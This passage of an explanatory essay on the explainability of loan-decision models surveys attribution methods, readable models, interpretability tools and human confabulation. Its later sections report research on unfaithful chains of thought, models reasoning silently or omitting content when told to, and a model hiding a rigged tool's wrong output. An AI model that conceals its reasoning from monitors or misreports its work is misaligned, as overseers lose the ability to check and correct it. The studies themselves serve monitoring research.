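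The problem also arises when the correlation is imperfect, as it usually is in real data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of income and the debt-to-income ratio, which typically have a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.85 in lending data. If a lender retrains the same type of model on the same data with different random numbers, a standard explanation tool may rank income as the main factor about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio the other half. The notice of reasons that US lenders must send could then change with the random numbers. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent had unstable rankings of this kind.

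Caraker and colleagues also give a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning without ties. Their argument is that if two equally good models rely most on different inputs, a faithful ranking of one must differ from a faithful ranking of the other. They recommend averaging each input's importance score over at least 25 retrained models, and reporting a tie where the averages are too close to separate.

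Averaging over two dozen models would suit an examiner who wants to know what the lender's data support. It is less useful to the applicant, because only one model was used to decide her application. If that model relied on her postcode, an average over other models would hide this from her.

### Dividing the credit among the inputs

The heat maps and rankings above come from attribution methods, which divide the credit for one output among the inputs. The simplest is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. The heat maps of the horse pictures came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output and passes shares of it back through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share.

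For tables of data the best-known tool is SHAP. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide what a team has earned among its members. The idea is to start from a baseline application and add the applicant's facts one at a time, noting how much the output changes each time. Since the result can depend on the order, one does this for every possible order and takes the average. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give the general formula for the share *φ*ᵢ of input *i* among *n* inputs:

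*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set. *v*(*S*) is the output when only the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

Two simple models of risk use the same inputs, where *x*₁ = 1 means unpaid debts, *x*₂ = 1 means a recent move, and the baseline is 0 for both inputs. The product model is *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂, and the sum model is *f* = 0.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂. Both models give a risk of 1 to an applicant who has unpaid debts and has recently moved.

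| | Product model | Sum model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither fact | 0 | 0 |
| Risk with debts only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Risk with the move only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Risk with both | 1 | 1 |
| Change when debts are added before the move | 0 | 0.5 |
| Change when debts are added after the move | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Shapley value of debts** | **0.5** | **0.5** |
| **Shapley value of the move** | **0.5** | **0.5** |
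| Fall in risk if she clears her debts | 1 | 0.5 |

The explanations are identical, but clearing her debts would have a different effect under each model. If the bank refuses anyone with a risk above 0.4, she would then get the loan under the product model but be refused again under the sum model. The Shapley values are correct in both cases, but averaging over the orders removes the information about whether the two facts affect her risk in combination or separately.

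Shapley values are popular partly because no other method meets four conditions that sound reasonable, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists:

- The shares add up to the difference between this output and the average output.
- Inputs that play the same role get equal shares.
- An input that makes no difference gets nothing.
- If a model is the sum of two others, its shares are the sums of theirs.

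For a linear model, each share is *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ), the weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average *μ*ᵢ. For the sum model with an average of zero, this gives 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, as in the table.

The formula also shows that an input's contribution depends on the comparison group. Suppose a linear model lowers its risk estimate by 0.01 for every £1,000 of income. Compared with customers who earn £40,000 on average, the applicant's £30,000 adds 0.10 to her estimated risk. Compared with customers who earn £25,000 on average, it subtracts 0.05. The bank could truthfully tell her either that her income counted against her or that it counted in her favour.

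An exact calculation has to cover every combination of inputs. The pneumonia records had 46 inputs for each patient, or about 70 trillion combinations, so tools usually estimate the values. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard in general, like several of the searches for short explanations described earlier.

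Even exact SHAP values can be misleading. Létoffé and colleagues discuss a model with two yes-or-no inputs. If *x*₁ is 1, the output is always 1. If *x*₁ is 0, the output is −0.5 when *x*₂ is 0 and 1.5 when *x*₂ is 1. For someone with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 1, *x*₁ alone guarantees the output, so changing *x*₂ would do nothing. Yet *x*₁ gets a SHAP value of 0 and *x*₂ gets 0.25.

This happens because SHAP fills in the missing inputs with averages. The average output over all four combinations is 0.75. Learning *x*₁ first raises it by 0.25, to 1. Learning *x*₂ first raises it to 1.25, and learning *x*₁ after that lowers it by 0.25, back to 1. The two changes from learning *x*₁ cancel out. The result does reflect that *x*₂ matters a great deal to people whose *x*₁ is 0, but it would lead someone whose *x*₁ is 1 to conclude wrongly that her own *x*₁ was irrelevant. Létoffé and colleagues propose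 keeping the Shapley formula but replacing the averages with a measure based on whether a set of facts guarantees the output.

### Why the shares don't show what to change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that if income added 0.2 to an applicant's risk, it doesn't follow that more income would reduce it. Applicants are still likely to read a feature's share of the risk as advice.

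A model whose only input is income shows why. The shares must add up to the difference between the applicant's risk and the average, so income gets all of it. If her risk is 0.6 and the average is 0.4, income's share is 0.2. That share would be the same whether a pay rise lowered her risk or, because of an odd bump in the model at her income, raised it. The share depends on how the model scores other people, but she wants to know how small changes in her own income would affect her risk.

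Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many inputs. For any share and any behaviour near the applicant, some model has both, provided that the type of model is flexible enough, as neural networks usually are. So someone who sees only the share can do no better than guess whether more income would help. The theorem covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input. It doesn't apply to linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere.

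The proof covers all possible networks and might matter less for the ones people actually train, so the researchers trained networks on standard datasets and checked what happened when they changed one input at a time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance. Simpler methods such as the gradient could do better on simple tables, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For the applicant, this means entering a higher income and looking at the new risk, which is how the counterfactual explanations described earlier work.

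### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Another problem with heat maps is that they look convincing. If a map outlines the bird in a picture, a viewer readily believes that the network recognised the bird. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether these maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards, and computed the maps again. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change.

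The maps from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM changed, but those from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same. These unchanged maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and has no training. In the Integrated Gradients maps, the pluses and minuses became scrambled, but a viewer could still make out the bird. The team also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the answers, and some of the resulting maps still looked plausible.

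Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, questioned the story of the source tag in the same way. They put a translucent watermark on 80 per cent of their dog pictures and 20 per cent of their cat pictures, so that a network could use it as a shortcut. For comparison, they made one collection with the watermark on half the pictures of each animal and another with no watermarks. Networks trained with this shortcut relied on it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.92 on pictures with the same pattern, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

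The heat maps, however, did not distinguish these networks from the others. All five methods highlighted the watermark in every case, even for networks that had never seen one in training. The presence of a watermark in the picture explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in how much importance the maps gave to that area, while its usefulness as a clue in training explained at most 3 per cent.

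One of the methods, with the same settings, had been used to discover the source tag. That discovery still stands, because Lapuschkin and colleagues had also cut out the tag and pasted it onto a Ferrari. Their heat maps also differed between the two programs for the same picture, so the maps depended partly on the program. Heat maps can be useful for finding correlations to test. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that audits using explanation methods have repeatedly uncovered hidden failures in accurate models. But a highlighted watermark is weak evidence that a model relies on it until somebody removes the watermark and checks whether the answer changes.

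The "dead salmon" paper of December 2025 extends the criticism to what researchers find inside networks. Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a language network with entirely random weights, then trained a small classifier to predict from its activations whether a review was positive. The network had learned nothing about films or praise, but the classifier did better than chance because the activations still depended on the words in the sentences. The same thing happens with sparse autoencoders, as the previous section described. Information can be present in a network's activations without the network using it.

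### What a good check needs

Suppose an analyst says that the bank's network refused the applicant because of her postcode. The analyst can test this with an intervention, changing only the postcode and running the network again. If the form also includes her branch and landline number, these may also indicate where she lives, so the analyst should change all three together as well as separately.

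If the claim comes from a heat map, a ranking or a pattern in the activations, the analyst should also run the same procedure on a null model, a network that can't have the property in question. This could be the random copy suggested earlier for sparse autoencoders or a network trained on shuffled repayment records. The real network's result should be compared with the null model's, not just with chance, because a random network may beat chance too. Méloux and colleagues point out that this need not take much computation. If the real network is no different from 20 randomised copies, its result has only about a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding all of theirs.

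Finally, the explanation should predict the network's answers in cases that nobody used to produce it, including cases where rival explanations disagree. "She was refused for her postcode" and "she was refused for her income" predict the same answers for everyone who fits the usual pattern, so a thousand correct predictions about such people would not favour either. The analyst should write down what each explanation predicts for low earners in Hill and high earners in Dock before running the network.

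Méloux and colleagues do not ask this of exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. A bank that gives an applicant a reason for its decision is past the exploratory stage.

### Using a readable model instead

All these checks are necessary because nobody can read the network. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for decisions with serious consequences we should avoid the problem by using a model that people can read.

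Rudin mainly objects to explaining a model with a second, simpler model that imitates it. Such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the original, one could use it instead. If the two models agree in 90 per cent of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the person who receives it can't tell that it is wrong.

A model that imitates another well may still rely on different facts, because when two facts are correlated, as postcode and income are, a model that uses one can look like a model that uses the other. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race in the same way. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and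 that it may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

COMPAS also illustrates Rudin's case against complexity. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes is as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries for each person. If typists get 1 per cent of the entries wrong, nearly three-quarters of the forms will contain an error. She suspects that such scores remain in use because a company can charge for a secret formula but would struggle to charge for three rules that anyone can copy.

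Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate where the data consist of meaningful columns such as income and debts, although many people assume otherwise. Loan repayment is noisy, because people lose their jobs or fall ill in ways that can't be predicted from an application form. This noise makes it hard to tell from the data which model is best, so many different models end up about equally accurate. This is the Rashomon effect, on which she bases her argument in the 2026 interview. The larger this set of models is, the more likely it is to contain one simple enough to read. She and her collaborators have proved versions of this under very general conditions, and she names loan decisions as a case where it applies. The set may also contain models that meet additional requirements, such as fairness rules.

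The argument makes it likely that a good readable model exists, but the bank still has to look for it. Caruana and colleagues had encouraging results. Their readable model scored 0.858 on one set of pneumonia records, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, while two standard methods that are hard to read scored 0.846 and 0.849. In predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it scored almost the same as the best of them. But the most basic readable models can do much worse. In the 1990s, on another set of pneumonia records, logistic regression, which is one of these basic models, scored 0.77, while a neural network scored 0.86.

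Such models may still be hard to understand as a whole. The pneumonia model consists of 56 graphs, and Rudin cites research suggesting that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. But a doctor can check each graph separately, which nobody can do with the weights of a network.

Readable models can also become more accurate because people can correct them. Rudin describes how her team tried to predict failures in New York's electricity grid from messy records, some from the nineteenth century. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. With the readable ones, engineers could see what was wrong with the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm could.

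Defenders of neural networks have a stronger case with images and language. The same pixel may show part of a horse in one picture and sky in the next, so no short list of rules about pixels will recognise a horse. Nobody has written a points table that can interpret a letter either. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but she thinks researchers can build some kinds of readability into such networks without making them less accurate. If the bank wants a program to read scanned documents or an applicant's covering letter, it probably needs a neural network.

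The reply is much weaker for the risk estimate itself. Rudin expects little difference in accuracy between readable models and black boxes on data such as income, debts and years at an address. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, recommends that when the stakes are high, people always try to build a readable model as accurate as the black box. A bank that prefers a network for such data should at least be able to show that it tried a readable model and how much accuracy it would have lost by using it. The exception would be tables without meaningful columns, such as thousands of raw card transactions, where a network may find combinations that no analyst has thought of.

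Readable models learn shortcuts too. When Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia records two decades later, their model again predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. This time they could see the effect on a graph and set it to zero. Other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. The team suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but they would have had to find out how the hospitals had treated them to be sure.

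## Asking a language model for its reasons

Unlike a points table or a risk network, a language model will answer in full sentences when asked why a loan was refused. How reliable the answer is depends on which program made the decision. If the bank's risk network refused the applicant and a chatbot only writes the letters, the chatbot has no access to the network's activations, so it can only repeat the reasons the bank has given it or produce plausible ones. In the other case, the language model itself reads the application, writes "refused" and is then asked why.

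The model writes its explanation one piece at a time, like all its text, and has no log of its earlier calculations. Attention can draw on activations from when the model read the application, so information about the decision may still be available. But training doesn't normally check an explanation against that information. The first stage rewards predicting what people write, and people who write about refused loans mention debts and income. Later stages reward answers that score well with human raters or other programs. These scores are usually based only on the text, so they don't show whether it describes what happened inside the model.

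### The carried one

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's explanation of how it added two numbers with the circuit that did the addition. For 36 + 59, one path in the circuit estimated the sum at roughly 92, and another computed from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the sum ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens.

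The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, cite this work as showing that what a language model reports about an addition "has little to do with how it actually attained the result". The school method is a good justification for the answer, 95, but it does not describe how the model reached it. The model probably learned to add from correct sums in its training data, which rewarded any method that worked, and learned to describe adding from textbooks, which showed how people explain their sums. A model that decides on loans could likewise learn from past decisions which applications to refuse, and from old letters how to explain a refusal.

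A single kind of task can't show how often this happens. Addition may be an especially bad case, because a model can repeat the standard explanation of how to add without any information about its own calculation.

### Reasons written before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is more likely to be faithful than an explanation given afterwards, because the model reads it while producing the answer. Writing it also lets the model carry out more steps. A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out before it must write the next piece of text, but it can write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue from there.

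In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) saw this as an opportunity, because people or programs can read the reasoning and look for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They warned that the opportunity may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, mentions what swayed its answer. The researchers asked a model the same question with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If the model switched to that answer when given the hint, the hint had probably made the difference. Models' answers also vary from run to run, so such a test has to allow for switches that would have happened anyway. The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

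Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI's 'Thinking' Text Is Hiding the Real Reasoning 75% of the Time*. When the hint was a message suggesting that the model had gained unauthorised access to information, the figure was 41 per cent. IBTimes UK concludes that models reveal less when the truth is more troubling, but by its own figures Claude mentioned this hint more often. The word "hiding" in the title also suggests an intention, which the experiment didn't test. The model may have used the hint in a way that never affected what it wrote about its reasoning.

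A bank could run this test on its own model by adding to an applicant's file a note that the branch manager would prefer a refusal. If the model approves the loan without the note and refuses it with the note, but its reasoning covers only the applicant's debts, then the reasoning has left out the note, which changed the decision.

If a model relied on such notes in ten cases, with an independent 25 per cent chance of mentioning the note in each, a bank that read all ten chains of thought would have a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one mention. The applicant has only her own case, with a 75 per cent chance that the reasoning omits the note. This fits the study's conclusion, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, that reading chains of thought can help to identify common problems but is unreliable as the only safeguard.

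According to The Decoder, the omissions were more frequent in tasks that don't require detailed reasoning. A model that has to multiply two long numbers may need to write down the steps, but it can follow a hint without writing anything down. It could use an applicant's postcode just as easily, so written reasoning offers the least protection against the kind of shortcut the examiner is worried about.

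### Testing a report against a known answer

A model's reports of its reasons are hard to check because nobody knows in advance what a correct report would say. In another set of experiments in 2025, Lindsey got round this by deciding what the model should report. He recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an inserted thought. Models could sometimes name the concept, according to the summary in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026).

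Such an experiment also needs trials in which nobody inserts a thought. A model that always reports an inserted thought would detect every real one, but its reports would be uninformative. Even a correct report shows only that the model has access to one strong, artificial change, not that it could report the many small influences behind a refusal.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) examines which activations a model can report. The researchers work at Anthropic and studied several versions of its model Claude.

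### The Jacobian lens

Their method, the Jacobian lens, translates the activations at any layer into a list of words that those activations make the model more likely to write, now or later. It works on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that all the layers share. Let *h* be this list at a chosen layer and position in the text, and *h*′ the list at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The researchers ran the model on 1,000 texts and calculated how much a small change in each number of *h* changes each number of *h*′. Averaging the results over all texts and positions gives a table:

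*J* = average of ∂*h*′/∂*h*

The model already has another table, *W*, which it uses at the last layer to turn the list into a score for every piece of text it could write next. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens combines the two tables:

scores = *W* × *J* × *h*

Suppose the list has only two numbers, which are 2 and 1 at a middle layer. At the last layer, the first number is the score for "garden" and the second is the score for "debts". An older method, the logit lens, applies *W* directly to the middle layer, which gives "garden" 2 and "debts" 1. But suppose the later layers, on average, move the first number to the second position unchanged, and move the second number to the first position halved. The final list is then 0.5 and 2, so the Jacobian lens ranks "debts" highest.

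The averaging separates what a model could write from what it happens to write in one context. Someone reading a file about an indebted gardener may be thinking about debts without mentioning them in the next sentence. The lens is meant to find the equivalent in a model, activations that would lead it to write "debts" in a context where the word was relevant.

Each word piece has its own direction in the stream. The J-space is the set of activations one can build by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, and subtracting none. Without the limit, one could build almost any activation, because there are more directions than numbers in the stream. Gurnee and colleagues found that about 25 directions were active at a time, and that together they never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations.

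### Changing the silent words

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" at the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on three models with 50 prompts that required a similar unstated step. The answer changed to fit the new word in 54 per cent of trials on the smallest model and 70 per cent on the other two, so the lens had often found something the model was using. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens also showed the results of each step, 21, 42 and 49, in the correct order.

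A single swap can affect several kinds of answer. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers replaced "France" with "China", and the model then answered four questions about France with Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers, perhaps because the lens doesn't accurately capture how the model represents small numbers.

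The model's reports also seem to come from the J-space. In one test, the researchers asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the activation pattern for each item into a part inside the J-space, which held 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, and the remainder. When they replaced the J-space part with another item's, the new item appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. When they replaced the remainder instead, this happened in 5 per cent of trials.

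The researchers then returned to the inserted thoughts. They wrote the beginning of the model's answer so that it already claimed to have detected a thought, although they had inserted nothing. The model's most likely completion was "elephant". It does not seem to have made this up as it answered, because the lens had shown "elephant" while the model was still reading the question. When the researchers added the "lightning" direction at that stage, the model named lightning instead, and it also named the inserted concept in most of the trials with other concepts. These trials show that the model can name what is in its J-space, but they are weaker evidence that it can tell when somebody has put something there.

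### What fails and what survives

Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space to find out what it is for. They removed its ten most active directions at every position in the text and across a range of layers, except any direction for a word the model was about to write.

| Largely survived | Fell below a smaller, intact model |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Facts that depend on an unspoken step |
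| Finding an answer in a passage | Summaries |
| Judging whether a text is positive | Translation |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Writing sonnets |

The model still wrote fluently and predicted most ordinary text as before. But in the strongest version of the test, its score on questions with an unspoken step fell to nearly zero. Its score on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in the J-space.

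Another experiment shows how a model can use information without having it available to report. The model could continue a text with lines of roughly equal length and break the lines in the right places, so it must have tracked the number of characters. No numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping the forties for the sixties there didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear there, and the model answered 46 without the swap and 65 with it.

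The question brought the number into the J-space. If a bank's model had used the applicant's postcode in this automatic way, asking about the postcode might bring it there for the first time, and the model's answer would reveal little about the postcode's part in the refusal. An investigator should use the lens at the point where the model decides, before anyone asks for a reason. Even if the lens found no postcode then, the model might still have used it.

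A list of words is also a poor record of reasoning. "Postcode", "risk" and "unfair" could mean that the model counted the postcode against the applicant, or that it refused to use the postcode because that would be unfair. The lens doesn't show how concepts are connected, and it works best for concepts whose name is a single token. At some layers, Gurnee and colleagues could not make sense of the words. They don't claim that every harmful plan would appear in the J-space, because the model might carry out a well-practised one automatically.

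### How far the comparison with the brain goes

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain consists largely of specialised systems that work in parallel and without awareness, and we become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace where many of these systems can use it. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of the theory, commented on the findings after several exchanges with Anthropic.

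Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. They see the same arrangement as in people, with a small store of reportable information used for flexible reasoning and a large amount of routine processing outside it. The workspace also arose through training rather than by design. Their enthusiasm calls for some caution, since the theory is their own and Gurnee and colleagues designed the experiments around it.

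At first they did not find ignition, a feature that the theory predicts. Ignition is their term for the way a stimulus enters awareness in the brain, either abruptly or not at all. In response, the Anthropic team fed the model blends of two country names. In the early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the model they switched sharply to one country or the other.

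The capacity of the J-space also seems closer to that of human working memory, which holds three or four items, than its count of about 25 concepts suggests. Many of the 25 are near-synonyms or parts of the same idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time, and only one or two in any single layer.

The brain also sustains a thought through loops of activity, whereas a language model passes information through its layers in one direction and can start again only by writing another piece of text. The model can use everything earlier in the conversation, while human working memory fades within seconds. Dehaene and Naccache add that the J-space has no dedicated cells, and that Claude has no body or lasting memory of events. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

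Dehaene and Naccache point out that people often invent explanations of their own mental processes. They suspect that the J-space has the same limitation, though they consider the evidence insufficient so far. This possible similarity is the one most relevant to the applicant.

### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder produces whole sentences where the lens produces single words. It resembles the sparse autoencoders described earlier, but uses a piece of text in place of a list of features. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives a list of activations *h* and writes a description *z*. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the list. Training rewards the pair for making this error small:

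|*h* − reconstruction from *z*|²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the copy by the share of the variation in the activations that it recovers. If always guessing the average activations gives an average squared error of 1 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the score is 0.7. Their autoencoders scored 0.3 to 0.4 after initial training on summaries that another model had written, and later reached 0.6 to 0.8.

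A good score doesn't prove that the description is true, or even that it means what it seems to mean. The two copies could develop a private code, for example by using the order of the paragraphs to carry the information. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the points, paraphrased them and translated them into French before passing them on. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

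They also compared the descriptions with the text the model had been reading and found that many specific claims were false. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description might name a source that the passage never mentioned. The researchers call this confabulation, psychologists' term for sincere but false accounts of one's own reasons. Claims about the general theme were more reliable, as were claims that recurred at several nearby positions. Removing true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

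These checks cover only claims about the text. A claim such as "the model suspects a test" can't be checked against a passage, so the researchers looked for indirect evidence, for example by editing a description and seeing whether the model's behaviour changed. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description of its activations suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed in about half the attempts, though some of the new lines were odd.

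In another case, they asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculating tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, so a user would have assumed that the answer came from the tool. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it had already worked out 491 before using the tool. Circuit tracing supported this, showing that the model drew on both numbers but more strongly on its own.

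The descriptions can also point to causes outside the model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, as if the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the team to look for faulty training examples, and they found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language. The descriptions were useful here, although doubtful, because they suggested where to look and the team could use the training data to confirm them.

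An investigator could use the method on the loan model in the same way. If the descriptions repeatedly mention the applicant's postcode, she can change the postcode and run the model again. She shouldn't put the description in a letter to the applicant as the reason for the refusal. The verbaliser is a language model that nobody can fully explain, and it may infer things that the activations don't contain. It also writes about 500 pieces of text for each list of activations, which takes too much computation to use it on every word of a long document.

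### Less reasoning on the page

Chains of thought have become harder to read. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) recounts observations by Bronson Schoen, whose main job at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, is to read the chains of thought of leading models. Words such as "illusions", "vantage" and "marinade" became far more frequent during training than in ordinary English. Schoen estimates that they have roughly their usual meaning a third of the time and are too vague to interpret the rest of the time. A model asked in conversation why it kept writing "illusions" may reply that it never used the word.

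Some models also seem to write down less of their reasoning. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers said this of OpenAI's Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought. Ward, Gould and Woodruff explain in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that silent reasoning makes dangerous plans harder to catch. They add that it may also drift further from human patterns of thought, because the model no longer has to express it in the kind of text it learned from people.

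OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) suggests that the trend will continue. Models that are better at predicting text after the first stage of training are also better at reasoning without writing, and some changes in architecture improve this ability too. Later training can make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects chains of thought to become less informative as models become more intelligent. If so, developers can't easily avoid the problem, because the intelligence they are aiming for is one of its causes.

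On 2 December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from its own tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

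One test used mathematics problems that the models had to solve without writing any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only problems that would take at most about six. These times are estimates, and the results may not carry over to tasks outside mathematics. But a person probably takes less than 40 minutes to decide on an ordinary loan application, so a model of this kind might be able to do it without written reasoning.

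AISI also told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use, without such instructions.

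## Asking a person for their reasons

The loan officer read the application, had a bad feeling and refused it. If the investigator asks what caused the feeling, she may well mention the applicant's debts. A language model can give a similarly plausible answer without describing what happened inside it. Psychologists have tested whether people do the same, mostly by influencing them without their knowledge and then asking what influenced them.

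### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known test, which looked like a consumer survey. In it, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

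In another test, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". When they later had to name a detergent, they were more likely than other students to say "Tide". Across eight tests, the memorised words doubled the share who gave the expected answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the words, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mother used Tide. Some of them were probably right, because about half of those who gave the expected answer would have given it anyway. The experiment can't show which ones.

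Even when people report their reasons correctly, they may be guessing. In an older experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. Maier casually set one cord swinging, and within 45 seconds people typically found the solution, which was to use a cord as a pendulum. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned his hint. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which helped nobody solve the problem. All of them credited this useless hint instead of the real one.

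Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be especially unlikely to notice effects of order and contrast, because these seem absurd as reasons. A loan officer might judge an average application more harshly because she had just read an excellent one. She would know that she had read both, but it would probably not occur to her that the first had affected her judgement of the second.

### Does the decider know more than an onlooker?

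According to Nisbett and Wilson, when people are asked why they made a decision, they judge what would plausibly lead someone to make it, as an onlooker would, rather than consulting a memory of how they decided. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file about a candidate for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five things: whether the file described the candidate as attractive, whether it gave her an excellent academic record, whether it mentioned that she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether it mentioned a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her.

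The researchers compared ratings of the different versions to measure how much each of the five had actually influenced the readers. The readers said how much each had influenced them, and outsiders who had never seen the file guessed how much each would influence somebody. In the table, 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| What the readers judged | Match between their reports and the real effects | Match between their reports and the outsiders' guesses |
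|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Her sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Her flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

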